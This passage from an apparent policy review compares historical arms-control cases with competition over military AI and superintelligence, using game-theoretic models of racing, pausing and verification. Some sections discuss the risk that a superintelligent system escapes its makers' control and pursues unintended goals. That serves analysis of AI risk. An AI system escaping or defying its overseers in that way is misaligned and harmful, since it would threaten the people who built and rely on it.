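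Japan's position changed more. After its army seized Manchuria in 1931, its leaders saw less value in good relations with the other naval powers. By 1934 its negotiators were demanding 70 percent of American strength in capital ships, 80 percent in heavy cruisers, and equality in submarines, destroyers and light cruisers. That December, the government announced that it would leave the Washington treaty in two years. Its delegates later walked out of a last conference in London.

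Maurer and Maurer trace this partly to a new view of the United States. Katō had believed that Japan could not compete with American industry. His successors decided that American industry would matter little if American politicians would not use it. President Franklin Roosevelt tried to bring Japan back to negotiations by limiting American naval building, but Japan kept building. In a trust dilemma, that restraint should have reassured Japan. Japanese naval leaders behaved more like players in a prisoner's dilemma, or like people who preferred to race.

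Some in Tokyo disagreed with them. Takahashi Korekiyo, who had been premier when Japan signed the treaty, was finance minister again in the 1930s and opposed large increases in military spending. Rebel soldiers murdered him in February 1936. A model that treats Japan as one player with fixed preferences leaves out this struggle, which changed Japan's preferences.

The Washington treaty required governments to tell each other when they laid down a capital ship and how large it would be, but gave nobody a right to inspect. This seems to have been enough in the 1920s, because battleships took years to build in shipyards that others could watch. Later, Japan built cruisers that exceeded the limits while the treaties were nominally in force, and concealed the size of its Yamato-class battleships. Racing theory assumes that large ships are hard to hide, but this is true only as long as outsiders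 can see the shipyards.

The treaties made a significant difference, since they held back battleship building for fourteen years. Skeptics are right that they did not survive a serious quarrel. The powers also converted some of the capital ships due to be scrapped into aircraft carriers, which turned out to be the more important weapon in the Second World War.

Maurer and Maurer conclude that rivals accept limits when they fear American power, and they recommend an American buildup as the best route to future agreements. The events of 1921 support this view, since fear of being outbuilt led Japan to negotiate. Their account of the late 1930s supports it less. When Roosevelt finally ordered a huge fleet, Japan's leaders still refused to compromise, and the same fear led them to attack in 1941, before the fleet was ready.

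### A survey of attempts at control

Some scholars have compared many more cases, since one set of treaties cannot settle a general question. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, list 44 attempts to control weapons, from ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Building on earlier work by legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, they use two criteria to explain how these attempts turned out.

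The first is desirability. A state weighs a weapon's military value against its "horribleness", which covers cruel injuries, harm to civilians, and danger to political or military stability. The second is feasibility, which depends on:

- whether the agreement draws a clear line
- whether states can obey it in practice
- whether they can tell if others are obeying it
- how many states have to take part

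The rule limiting submarine attacks on merchant ships was one that many states wanted but could not follow. Maritime law required a warship to warn a merchant ship before attacking it and to provide for the safety of its crew. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its main protection, and it had no room for survivors. German submarines mostly obeyed the rule at the start of the First World War. But Britain armed its merchant ships and told their crews to treat any approaching submarine as hostile, and by early 1917 Germany had abandoned the rule.

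The London treaty of 1930 repeated the old rule against submarines sinking merchant ships without first getting the people aboard to safety, but within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. The same treaty had limited naval building for several years, probably because governments find it easier to keep complicated rules in peacetime than in battle. Scharre and Lamberth make this point about the US-Soviet nuclear treaties, which also had complicated rules but needed only two parties.

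Desirability explains why states have largely given up poison gas but not nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons are more horrible, but their military value is too great to give up. Gas has some military value, since troops fight badly in masks, but most states have decided that it is not worth the suffering and the likely retaliation. Germany used gas extensively in the Second World War, though never against a power that could retaliate with gas. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that fear of retaliation matters far more than whether an agreement is legally binding, which fits the logic of repeated games.

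Skeptics can also find support in the survey, because many of the successful bans cover weapons that were not very effective. The two criteria are easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. Scharre and Lamberth drew them from much the same history that the criteria are used to explain, and they do not score each weapon on each factor, so nobody can say how often the criteria would have predicted the outcome.

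### The missing cases

Scharre and Lamberth judge that six of the 44 attempts failed and that three, including the naval treaties, were short-lived. The results of three others are unknown, and nearly all the rest had at least partial or temporary success. They also call arms control the exception among states, which can be true despite these successes because their list leaves out the many weapons that nobody tried to limit.

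Three of the 44 involved no explicit agreement. Soldiers in the First World War gave up sawback bayonets, and the United States and the Soviet Union each refrained from building large numbers of anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs, which could kill people while leaving buildings largely undamaged. All three count as successes. Tacit restraint surely fails sometimes, but historians may see those failures only as ordinary arms races.

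The list also omits failed talks. The naval treaties of 1922, 1930 and 1936 share one entry, but the failed Geneva conferences of 1927 and 1932–1934 have none, although Scharre and Lamberth describe them elsewhere. Counting conferences instead of treaties would give a much lower success rate.

These gaps can make a weak explanation look strong. If nine out of ten treaties followed expensive arms races, for example, that would seem to support the savings view. But if 81 out of 90 rivalries without a treaty were just as expensive, cost would have made no difference to the chance of agreement.

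The same caution applies to Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, who analyzed 128 treaties from 1817 to 2021. They used a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden and did the work at a two-day research event in April 2026, so their results are a first look. They sorted the treaties by how each one handles compliance:

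| Level of oversight | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Verified compliance | An independent body can check what states are doing |
| Demonstrated compliance | States report on themselves, and nobody checks |
| Consultation | States can raise concerns, but nothing binding follows |
| None | The treaty has no oversight |

The largest group, nearly 40 percent or about 50 treaties, had no oversight. This is a share of agreements, although a heading in the article describes it as a share of all regulated weapons. The two shares can differ because treaties and weapons don't match one to one.

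Wan and colleagues count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. The peak came as the Cold War ended, which supports the skeptics' claim that ambitious arms control follows better relations. Wan and colleagues say verification requires mutual trust at a moment of high mutual vulnerability. But they also say the most durable inspection systems arose when adversaries had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to discover it. The second statement describes rivals who need inspections because they do not trust each other. Counting treaties by decade cannot show which statement is right.

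A treaty can succeed without formal verification. Scharre and Lamberth consider the 1925 ban on using gas largely successful in the Second World War, although it had none. A treaty can also have many members without limiting competition between the main rivals. The convention on cluster munitions has 111 signatories, but the United States, Russia and China are not among them.

### Nuclear rivals with and without agreements

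A better design compares rivals that reached agreements to those that did not. Bonin did this for pairs of nuclear-armed states from 1949 onward, using qualitative comparative analysis, in which the researcher scores each case on several conditions. A condition is necessary if the outcome never occurs without it, and a combination of conditions is sufficient if the outcome always follows.

Bonin scored the military balance, the intensity of the rivalry, and the similarity of the two sides' nuclear doctrines, including their policies on using nuclear weapons first. The outcomes ranged from confidence-building measures, which reduce misunderstanding without limiting weapons, to arms limits and reductions. Bonin then studied three pairs in depth: the United States and Russia, India and Pakistan, and the United States and China.

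According to traditional deterrence theory, rivals should agree to arms control when both are confident that they could retaliate after an attack. Bonin argues that the effect of the military balance also depends on how hostile the rivals are and whether they think alike about what nuclear weapons are for. India and Pakistan had roughly equal nuclear forces and good economic reasons to stop racing, but they had agreed only on modest confidence-building measures, which is hard to explain if the prospect of savings for both sides is enough to produce arms control.

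The American and Soviet record counts against the skeptics because it shows that rivals can hold talks without friendlier relations. The two governments discussed a test ban during the crises over Berlin and Cuba, and they began negotiating limits on strategic weapons during the Vietnam War. Friendlier relations are also not enough to produce talks. American relations with China were at times much less hostile, yet the two countries had held very little official discussion of nuclear restraint when Bonin wrote.

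It is less clear that similar doctrines cause agreement, because negotiation can also bring doctrines closer, as American negotiators hoped it would in the talks before 1972. There are also few nuclear rivalries to compare, and even three yes-or-no conditions have eight possible combinations, so some of the patterns probably rest on very few cases.

### Political upheaval as a trigger

Interests and military balances usually change slowly, so they cannot easily explain why a treaty comes in one year and not another. Jane Vaynman, who wrote with Coe on why arms control is rare, uses domestic politics to explain the timing. Her book argues that a change of leader or social unrest can make agreement possible, according to CISAC's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), a summary from a security research center at Stanford University. Scholars often assume that such uncertainty makes cooperation harder.

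She describes two paths to an agreement. Some rivals have relied on informal understandings, and upheaval makes them doubt those understandings will last. They hedge by signing a formal agreement with light monitoring. Other rivals have expected each other to cheat, and upheaval gives them some reason to think the other side may have changed. They take a calculated risk on an agreement but protect themselves with intensive inspections.

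The treaties already discussed include plausible examples of both paths. In 1919 British and American officials reached a temporary understanding that the United States would slow its naval building. Harding then replaced Woodrow Wilson as president, and an assassin killed Japan's premier, Hara Takashi, eight days before the Washington conference opened. The Washington treaty had only light monitoring. The INF Treaty, by contrast, came after Gorbachev took power in the Soviet Union, which American officials expected to cheat, and it included intrusive inspections.

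But upheaval can also end restraint, as it did in Japan in the 1930s. And leaders change so often that most treaties will follow a change of leader. A fair test would compare how often rivals reached agreement in turbulent and calm periods, including turbulent periods when they did not even talk. Vaynman's argument is compatible with most of the other explanations. Upheaval may prompt rivals to reconsider a deal, and whether they want one may then depend on costs and the military balance.

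### The end of New START

Restraint between the United States and Russia broke down in stages. Maurer and Maurer report that by November 2023 Russia was refusing American inspections and avoiding meetings about the treaty. Both sides were still close to the treaty's limit of 1,550 deployed strategic weapons. That limit expired in February 2026 without a successor. Wan and colleagues note that, for the first time in decades, there is no formal framework for monitoring the two largest nuclear arsenals.

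Skeptics would predict the failure to replace New START after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Maurer and Maurer wrote in 2023 that a major agreement with Russia was out of reach until the fighting ended. But hostility alone does not fully explain the failure, since it did not stop the Cold War talks. New START also limited only two countries, while China was expanding its forces outside the treaty.

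What the two governments do without the treaty should be more informative. In Fearon's models, states arm more when each could build more before the other noticed, so losing inspections should slowly increase both arsenals. On the stability view, both sides could keep to the old limit informally as long as each expected the other to. Skeptics would expect each government to do what it had already planned and could afford.

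The first months after a treaty expires are too short to settle this. The Washington treaty expired at the end of 1936, but Japan's first new battleships, the Yamato class, joined the fleet only in the early 1940s. Nuclear arsenals could grow faster, because a country can put more warheads on missiles it already has. If both arsenals stay near 1,550 warheads for several years, outsiders will find it hard to tell tacit restraint from a lack of interest in building more. If both grow, the explanation will depend on whether Washington and Moscow are responding to each other or the United States is responding mainly to China.

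## Whether competition in military AI is a race that states would want to stop

The four explanations of arms control have different implications for military AI, depending on the kind of competition. If each side's spending mostly offsets the other's, the stability view implies that both could save money by agreeing to stop. If each side mainly wants its own forces to work better, there may be no race to stop, and an agreement could cover only particular dangers. If the first state to build some future system could dominate all the others, both sides might badly want an agreement and also have a strong motive to cheat.

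People use the phrase "AI arms race" for competition in both ordinary military AI and superintelligence, which raise different problems. Ordinary military AI includes software that finds targets, plans supply routes or steers drones. Superintelligence means AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field.

### Spending and the definition of an arms race

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre gave two reasons for rejecting the term "arms race". AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and armed forces were spending little on it. Bloomberg Government found about $5 billion of AI research and development in the US defense budget for 2020, or 0.7 percent of a total above $700 billion. Private companies were investing much more, but mostly not in weapons.

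The American request for fiscal year 2027 was far larger. The table uses figures from the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) and compares them with the department's total request of $1,450 billion. (The Department of War is the former Department of Defense.)

| Part of the request | Billions of dollars | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Government-owned AI computing infrastructure | 46.0 | 3.2% |
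| Classified "AI-enabled deterrence" projects | 2.4 | 0.2% |
| Extra money for leading AI projects | 0.5 | Under 0.1% |
| Drones and defenses against drones | 53.6 | 3.7% |
| **All four** | **102.5** | **7.1%** |

The first three lines come to 3.4 percent of the total, nearly five times the share in 2020. Growth from $5 billion to $48.9 billion in seven years would average about 39 percent a year before adjusting for inflation. The two amounts are not strictly comparable, because the $5 billion covers research and the $48.9 billion is mostly for computing infrastructure.

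Wallace's test, though, requires total military spending to grow by more than 10 percent a year after inflation. *Trump's FY27 Budget Proposal Includes $1.5T for Pentagon* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the request would raise spending by 42 percent, which would easily meet the test. But the administration sought the whole $102.5 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve some spending by a simple majority. Lawmakers had still not advanced the reconciliation package when a Senate subcommittee introduced its own defense bill, according to *US Senate subcommittee proposes $1.1 trillion for defense in 2027* (UA.News).

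The Senate's regular defense bill is much more modest. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* lists $3 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, for which the Pentagon wanted almost $55 billion. If $1.5 trillion is a 42 percent rise, the United States spent roughly $1.06 trillion in 2026. The Senate bill is close to that, at nearly $1.1 trillion, although it leaves out nuclear weapons and military construction.

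Wallace's definition requires more than one country's spending to surge, and the rivalry between them to cause the growth. China's military spending grew quickly in 2025 but stayed below his threshold. Fox News' *Pentagon Request Jumps From $225M To $55B For Drones* attributes the push for drones to causes outside the rivalry with China, namely the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, where cheap drones have overwhelmed expensive defenses. Scharre's conclusion therefore still holds under Wallace's definition, but his evidence that AI spending is small no longer does.

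### An official policy of speed

Under Huntington's wider definition, any buildup driven by a rival's buildup is an arms race. American officials say they are racing. In an "AI-first" strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued in January, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins." He ordered the department to give its forces the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release. A new board can waive any requirement not set by law, and military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose funding.

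Hegseth also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment," meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. In June, President Trump signed another memorandum to speed up the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. In it, he also told agencies to protect advanced models from foreign theft, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

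These documents are better evidence of what American officials believe than of a race in Huntington's sense. The public text of Hegseth's strategy refers to adversaries but names no rival country or foreign program. Much of it concerns the department's own slow procedures for buying software and sharing data, which would be a problem even without a rival.

In 2021, Scharre advised governments not to claim that there was an AI arms race, because rivals who believed it might test their systems less. Pressure to meet deadlines had already reduced testing of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. The program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. Testing was cut even though no foreign competitor was about to field a better aircraft. Fear of a rival would add to such pressure, and a 30-day deadline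 leaves little time to test a new AI model in realistic conditions.

Armed forces have reasons of their own to test AI, since an unreliable weapon may harm its owner first. But that incentive is limited, because commanders generally accept some accidents as part of the job. Accidents caused almost 32 percent of US military deaths between 2006 and 2020.

Competition over the speed of combat may be harder to escape. Weapons that choose and attack targets without waiting for human approval can react faster than those that need it. If one state uses them, its rival has a reason to do the same, and both may end up with the same military balance as before but less control over how a war escalates. Scharre compares this to automated stock trading, which has contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators responded by making exchanges halt trading when prices move too fast, but no regulator can impose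 a similar pause on two armies.

If speed brings an advantage whatever the other side does, this part of the competition is a prisoner's dilemma. But neither state necessarily wants to end competition in military AI altogether. Software that predicts when an engine will fail, for example, is useful even if the rival has it too, and is unlikely to make a crisis more dangerous. For ordinary military AI, states most plausibly share an interest in restraint over particular uses and over how they test their systems.

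### A race without a finish line

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) object that the competition has no finish line. The race to the Moon ended when astronauts landed there, but military AI can keep improving indefinitely. They argue that a state could win permanently only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it into lasting submission. Arbel and Tokson think American leaders should say so if they mean any of these things by "winning."

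They add that advances in AI spread to rivals. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 without explaining its methods. Competitors could still see that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Rivals can also train their own models on the outputs of a better one, a method called distillation. Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

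Some technological leads have lasted for decades, including those in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. Arbel and Tokson reply that these leads depend on factories, enormous investment and practical know-how, which are harder to copy than ideas about software. Military AI depends on both software and these harder-to-copy assets, so a rival might copy a targeting model within months but need years to build the drones, secure networks and trained units that make it useful. Hegseth's strategy also describes two decades of American combat data as an advantage that no other military can reproduce.

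Even if a leader's advances leak to its rivals, it can still widen its lead by going faster. Suppose the leader adds 10 points of capability each year, and the laggard, which advances only by copying, then closes half the gap. The gap settles at 10 points, or one year of the leader's progress. If the leader doubles its pace, the gap settles at 20 points, so its lead doubles in capability but is still one year in time. Arbel and Tokson's stronger claim, that a faster leader may pull its rivals along, would require copying to get easier as the leader speeds up.

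A lead of a few months could matter a great deal if AI progress became extremely fast. Such progress might come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own successors. Arbel and Tokson doubt that recursive self-improvement would give a durable advantage, because returns to research usually diminish and chips and electricity would still limit growth. People who expect a decisive race to superintelligence tend to disagree.

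### Superintelligence as a trust dilemma

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the beliefs of people who want the United States to race. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, comparable perhaps only with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument, along with the assumption that states are rational and care most about survival. They then argue that, under these same assumptions, racing is extremely dangerous.

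First, a rival might attack. Superintelligence could give a state a decisive advantage over a nuclear power only if it undermined that country's ability to retaliate. A government that saw this coming might sabotage or bomb data centers before the project was complete. The racing state could avoid this danger if its rival did not understand what was at stake, but then the rival would not be racing. The racing state could also try to hide the project, though its size would make that hard. Or the rival might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be close and leave no time for caution.

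Racing may produce no lasting lead if foreign spies can steal the research, but a rival that cannot steal it has more reason to attack.

Second, the state might lose control of the system. Katzke and Futerman give no probability for this, but they point out that a system able to defeat the strongest armies would also threaten its makers' survival if it pursued goals they had not intended. Gaining an advantage too suddenly for any rival to keep up would also require very rapid progress, which would leave researchers little time to adapt their methods of control.

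Third, whoever controlled the system would have as great an advantage over fellow citizens as over foreigners. Katzke and Futerman think an American victory could therefore destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect. This should worry a government that wants to preserve checks on its power, but a leader who wants to escape them may see it as a reason to race.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. In the trust dilemma introduced earlier, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. For other payoffs, the threshold is L / (L + G), where L is what a state loses by holding back instead of racing when its rival races, and G is what it gains by holding back instead of racing when its rival holds back.

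Katzke and Futerman's example uses payoffs of 10, 2, 1 and 0. Their printed table gives the 2 to a state that holds back while its rival races, which would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did. Their argument requires the 2 to go to the state that races alone, so the table below corrects this. The first row is the earlier trust dilemma, the second is their example, and the others vary it.

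| Both hold back | Only this state races | Both race | Only the rival races | How likely the rival's restraint must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Above 50% |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Above 11% |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | −20 | Above 72% |
| 10 | 2 | −18 | −20 | Above 20% |
| 10 | 12 | 1 | 0 | Restraint never pays |

The second row supports their claim that even weak evidence of a rival's restraint could be enough. But the third row may be more realistic, because a decisive advantage would leave the losing state at the winner's mercy. In that row, the necessary confidence rises to 72 percent. The fourth row is more favorable to their claim, because a mutual race is almost as bad as losing. In the last row, winning alone is better than mutual restraint, so the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Whether superintelligence is a trust dilemma therefore depends on how bad it would be to win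 a race as well as to lose one.

Another example from the same paper shows how a rational state could race despite the danger. Suppose American leaders believe that if the United States builds superintelligence, there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of it, and that if the United States holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, racing is the smaller risk. An agreement that cut China's chance below 10 percent would make holding back the better choice, even if they cared only about their own country.

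The fact that companies and governments are racing does not settle whether they should. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, imagines several cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do. The horses may contain treasure or hostile soldiers, and a city cannot tell which from how hard its neighbors are pulling.

### When self-interest favors a moratorium

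Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model the choice between racing to superintelligence and pausing to make it safe. Two states each choose once, and the result depends on these quantities:

- **Capability gap.** How far the leader is ahead.
- **Winner's advantage (*W*).** This runs from 0, if coming second costs nothing, to 1, if the winner takes everything.
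- **Cost of losing control (*C*).** A safe victory is worth 1, so *C* = 2 means that losing control is twice as bad as a safe victory is good.
- **Technological uncertainty (σ).** The higher this is, the less a lead in capability determines who wins.
- **Safety.** A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe for both sides. A state that pauses and wins has none.

Racing also makes a state faster. If σ is 0.1 and two equal states behave alike, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If only one races, its chance rises to 82 percent.

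In a winner-takes-all contest between two equal states, each has an expected payoff of 0.5 if both pause. A state that races alone can expect 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), which is less than 0.5 once *C* is above about 1.6. Above that level, each state would pause if it were sure that the other would. But if the rival is racing, pausing is better only when *C* is above about 8.9, because the state that pauses would probably lose and would still suffer any catastrophe the winner caused.

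The next table shows the values of *C* that lead to each outcome at different gaps, calculated from Roussel and colleagues' formulas, still with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1.

| Leader's chance if both behave alike | Both race | Both pause only if they trust each other | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
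| 88% | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

For someone who considers human extinction hundreds of times as bad as a safe victory is good, a pause is in both states' interest in every row. If leaders consider losing control only somewhat worse than losing to their rival, they will race. For values in between, equally matched rivals mainly need to trust each other. If one state is far ahead, it would pause whatever its rival did, but the rival would use the pause to catch up.

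Roussel and colleagues describe the temptation to race as strongest near parity, but their formulas give a more mixed result. Equal rivals may race even when *C* is quite high, but both could pause if they trusted each other. At a 73 percent chance for the leader, the range in which no amount of trust would get both to pause is wider than at parity, because the laggard gains so much by racing.

A smaller prize or more uncertainty makes a pause easier. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, the two limits for equal rivals fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. If *W* stays at 1 and σ doubles to 0.2, the limits fall to 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then improves a state's chances less.

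The 15 percent risk of catastrophe is a judgment based on surveys of AI researchers, in which 38 to 51 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. For equal rivals, raising the risk to 30 percent lowers the first limit to 0.6 but raises the second to 21. Because the model assumes that a more reckless race is also faster, each state can more easily prefer a mutual pause, but pausing alone becomes harder. If extra recklessness brought no extra speed, the case for a pause would be stronger.

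The model's assumption about what a pause achieves is also optimistic. After both states pause, one of them still wins, and always safely. This describes a delay in which the safety problem is solved. The Future of Life Institute, where two of the authors work, called for roughly that in October 2025. The model does not describe a permanent ban, under which neither state would get the prize, or a pause that ended before anyone knew how to control the technology. It also leaves out changes over time, other states and domestic politics, as the authors acknowledge.

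Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as damaging. They cite the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit in 2023, new government institutes for AI safety, and President Biden's order requiring companies to share safety test results. But President Trump rescinded Biden's order in 2025, and Hegseth's strategy gives priority to the danger of moving too slowly. Public concern may still be growing, but recent American policy offers little evidence that a moratorium is getting closer.

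### The case for going faster

The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks a slow course may be the more dangerous one. Her essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which she defines as a system that can reason, learn and plan in many fields. AGI need not be superintelligent.

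In her view, states blunder into crises because they misjudge each other's abilities and intentions. AI makes such mistakes more likely, since progress takes place in private code and data centers that outsiders cannot count as they count missiles. The riskiest time is therefore before AGI arrives, when everyone expects it and nobody knows how close a rival is. She compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's forces and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster development would shorten this period.

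AGI might then help prevent crises. A government could use it to predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or what sanctions would do to the world economy. Kreps suggests that governments and companies run their own simulations but agree on common formats and testing methods, so that leaders on both sides could compare forecasts.

Her argument requires that shortening the uncertain period reduce the risk of war by more than the rush increases it. If the period carries a 1 percent risk of a major war each year, the total risk is about 18 percent over twenty years but only 5 percent over five. If the rush raised the yearly risk to 4 percent, the total over five years would again be about 18 percent, so rushing would not have reduced it. Any added risk of losing control would further weaken the case for rushing.

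Kreps also assumes that rivals can follow each other's progress through published test results, computing use and similar signs. She admits that a state might do better by hiding its work while others are open, which is itself a prisoner's dilemma. Her argument therefore supports fast, visible development but gives little support to a secret race for military advantage.

In the same collection, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies under which they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Outside testing before a release often lasted days or weeks, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for months.

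Brundage and Kreps also disagree about timing. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected that by the end of 2027 AI would do nearly all economically valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people. Progress in 2026 has made Kreps's estimate harder to defend. If AGI will arrive soon anyway, acceleration would remove fewer years of uncertainty.

A blunter argument for speed is that the advantage is too large to give up. Roussel and colleagues quote a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute warning that a pause by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China." The commentary cited a plan to develop superintelligence, announced by the head of the Chinese company Alibaba and backed by more than $53 billion. This is a strong objection to pausing alone but a weaker one to a mutual pause, unless China would refuse to join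 or could cheat without the United States finding out in time.

### Three beliefs that divide the sides

Much of the disagreement is about how decisive a lead would be. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI would not overturn nuclear deterrence. A disarming strike would have to work the first time, without realistic tests, against an enemy that could use decoys, move its weapons and disconnect its systems from networks. If Fearon is right, a state could survive coming second, and racing would be less urgent. But there would also be less danger of a preemptive attack, which is one of Katzke and Futerman's main reasons for a treaty. Karl Mueller adds in another essay that leaders act on what they believe, so a false expectation of a disarming strike could still start a war.

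People also disagree about how likely a state is to lose control of superintelligence. That disagreement matters less for most ordinary military AI, where a failure could kill many people and even start a war but would not usually threaten both countries' existence. Hegseth's claim about slowness and alignment is easier to defend for software that schedules repairs than for a system that could defeat whole armies, but his strategy does not distinguish between the two.

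The third question is how close the rivals are, or think they are. Suppose *C* is 2 in Roussel and colleagues' model and the other values are as in the table. If two states each believe they have a 73 percent chance of winning, both would pause if they trusted each other, because each expects to win anyway. If each believes its chance is only 27 percent, both would race whether or not they trusted each other.

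In 1921, pessimism had the opposite effect and helped produce the Washington Naval Treaty. That treaty guaranteed each navy a fixed share of the ships, whereas a pause in this model leaves the laggard likely to lose. American politicians of both parties warn that China may overtake the United States in AI. If Chinese leaders also fear that their country may fall behind, a simple pause may appeal to neither government. An agreement would then have to promise something to whichever state finished second.

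## Whether limits on military AI could be verified at an acceptable cost

Even if an agreement offered enough to both the leader and the laggard, each would want proof that the other was keeping it. Inspectors can provide proof, but what they see may also help their own side in a war. Coe and Vaynman consider this monitoring trade-off the main obstacle to arms control and built a model to show why only some rivals can overcome it.

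### A floor and a ceiling on inspection

In the model, state B could build a new weapon and state A wants to stop it. In each period, A either offers terms to settle their dispute or takes costly action against B, such as an attack, sanctions or a buildup of its own. B decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the offer, and then whether to work on the weapon in secret. The work costs money and may fail, and A may not notice it in time.

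Without an agreement, B works on the weapon because having it would force A to offer better terms. A either tolerates this or spends resources to counter it. Both would do better if A offered good terms now and B gave up the weapon. For that deal to hold, inspections must make A likely enough to catch cheating that B would rather comply, without revealing so much that A would rather attack or outbuild B than keep the deal.

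A simplified calculation shows how the floor can rise above the ceiling. Suppose complying is worth 60 to B, while a secret weapons program is worth 100 if A misses it and 20 if A catches it. If A catches cheating with probability *q*, B can expect 100 − 80*q* from cheating, so B complies only if *q* is at least 50 percent.

Keeping the deal is worth 50 to A, and breaking it is worth 30 plus any advantage A has gained from the inspections. Suppose that inspections certain to catch cheating would give A an advantage of 25, and that inspections with a chance *q* of catching it would give A an advantage of 25*q*. A then keeps the deal if 30 + 25*q* is no more than 50, so *q* can be at most 80 percent.

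| Advantage A would gain from perfect inspections | Floor | Ceiling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | Any level from 50% up works |
| 25 | 50% | 80% | Levels from 50% to 80% work |
| 40 | 50% | 50% | Only 50% works |
| 50 | 50% | 40% | No level works |

In the last row, inspections thorough enough to deter B would also tempt A to attack, so the deal fails even though both states would prefer it to an arms race. A deal can also fail because B has more to gain from cheating. If an undetected program were worth 260 to B instead of 100, the floor would rise to 83 percent, above the second row's ceiling of 80 percent. These examples hold the terms of the settlement fixed. In the full model, A can offer B better terms, which widens the range but cannot always make a deal possible.

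Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections reveal nothing of military use beyond whether B is complying, a deal is always possible, however tempting the weapon is. B could then allow perfect inspection, so A would learn of any cheating immediately and could respond just as it would have without a deal. B would therefore gain nothing by signing and then cheating. If A's own satellites and spies can reveal enough to deter cheating, inspectors are unnecessary, and the limit on how much B can safely reveal doesn't matter.

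A cap can be easier to check than a ban. One secret nuclear weapon would matter much less if B were allowed a hundred than if it were allowed none, so A could accept a lower chance of detecting the weapon.

Coe and Vaynman assume in their model that A never sees cheating where there is none. They think occasional false alarms would not change their results much, but frequent ones would, because B might be punished even when it complied.

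### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had to prove to United Nations inspectors that it had given up chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. American intelligence had missed much of Iraq's nuclear program before the war, so it could not settle the question alone. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its weapons programs, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, but it continued to obstruct inspectors.

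Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear of being overthrown. The United States was trying to organize a coup, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The office that had concealed the weapons programs also guarded Saddam, and the palaces large enough to hide weapons work were his homes. Almost every visit Iraq obstructed involved a site of this kind. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, which helped lead to the 2003 invasion.

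Between the world wars, governments limited battleships but not armies or air forces. The British Admiralty thought it could learn about new warships without inspections. Aircraft were harder to check, since a factory could switch from civilian to military models. Inspections could have helped, as Allied supervisors had shown when they checked Germany's disarmament after 1919. But Britain refused permanent inspections because they would have revealed how small its stocks of war material were. It worried about its enemies learning this, but also about France, because the French might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend them.

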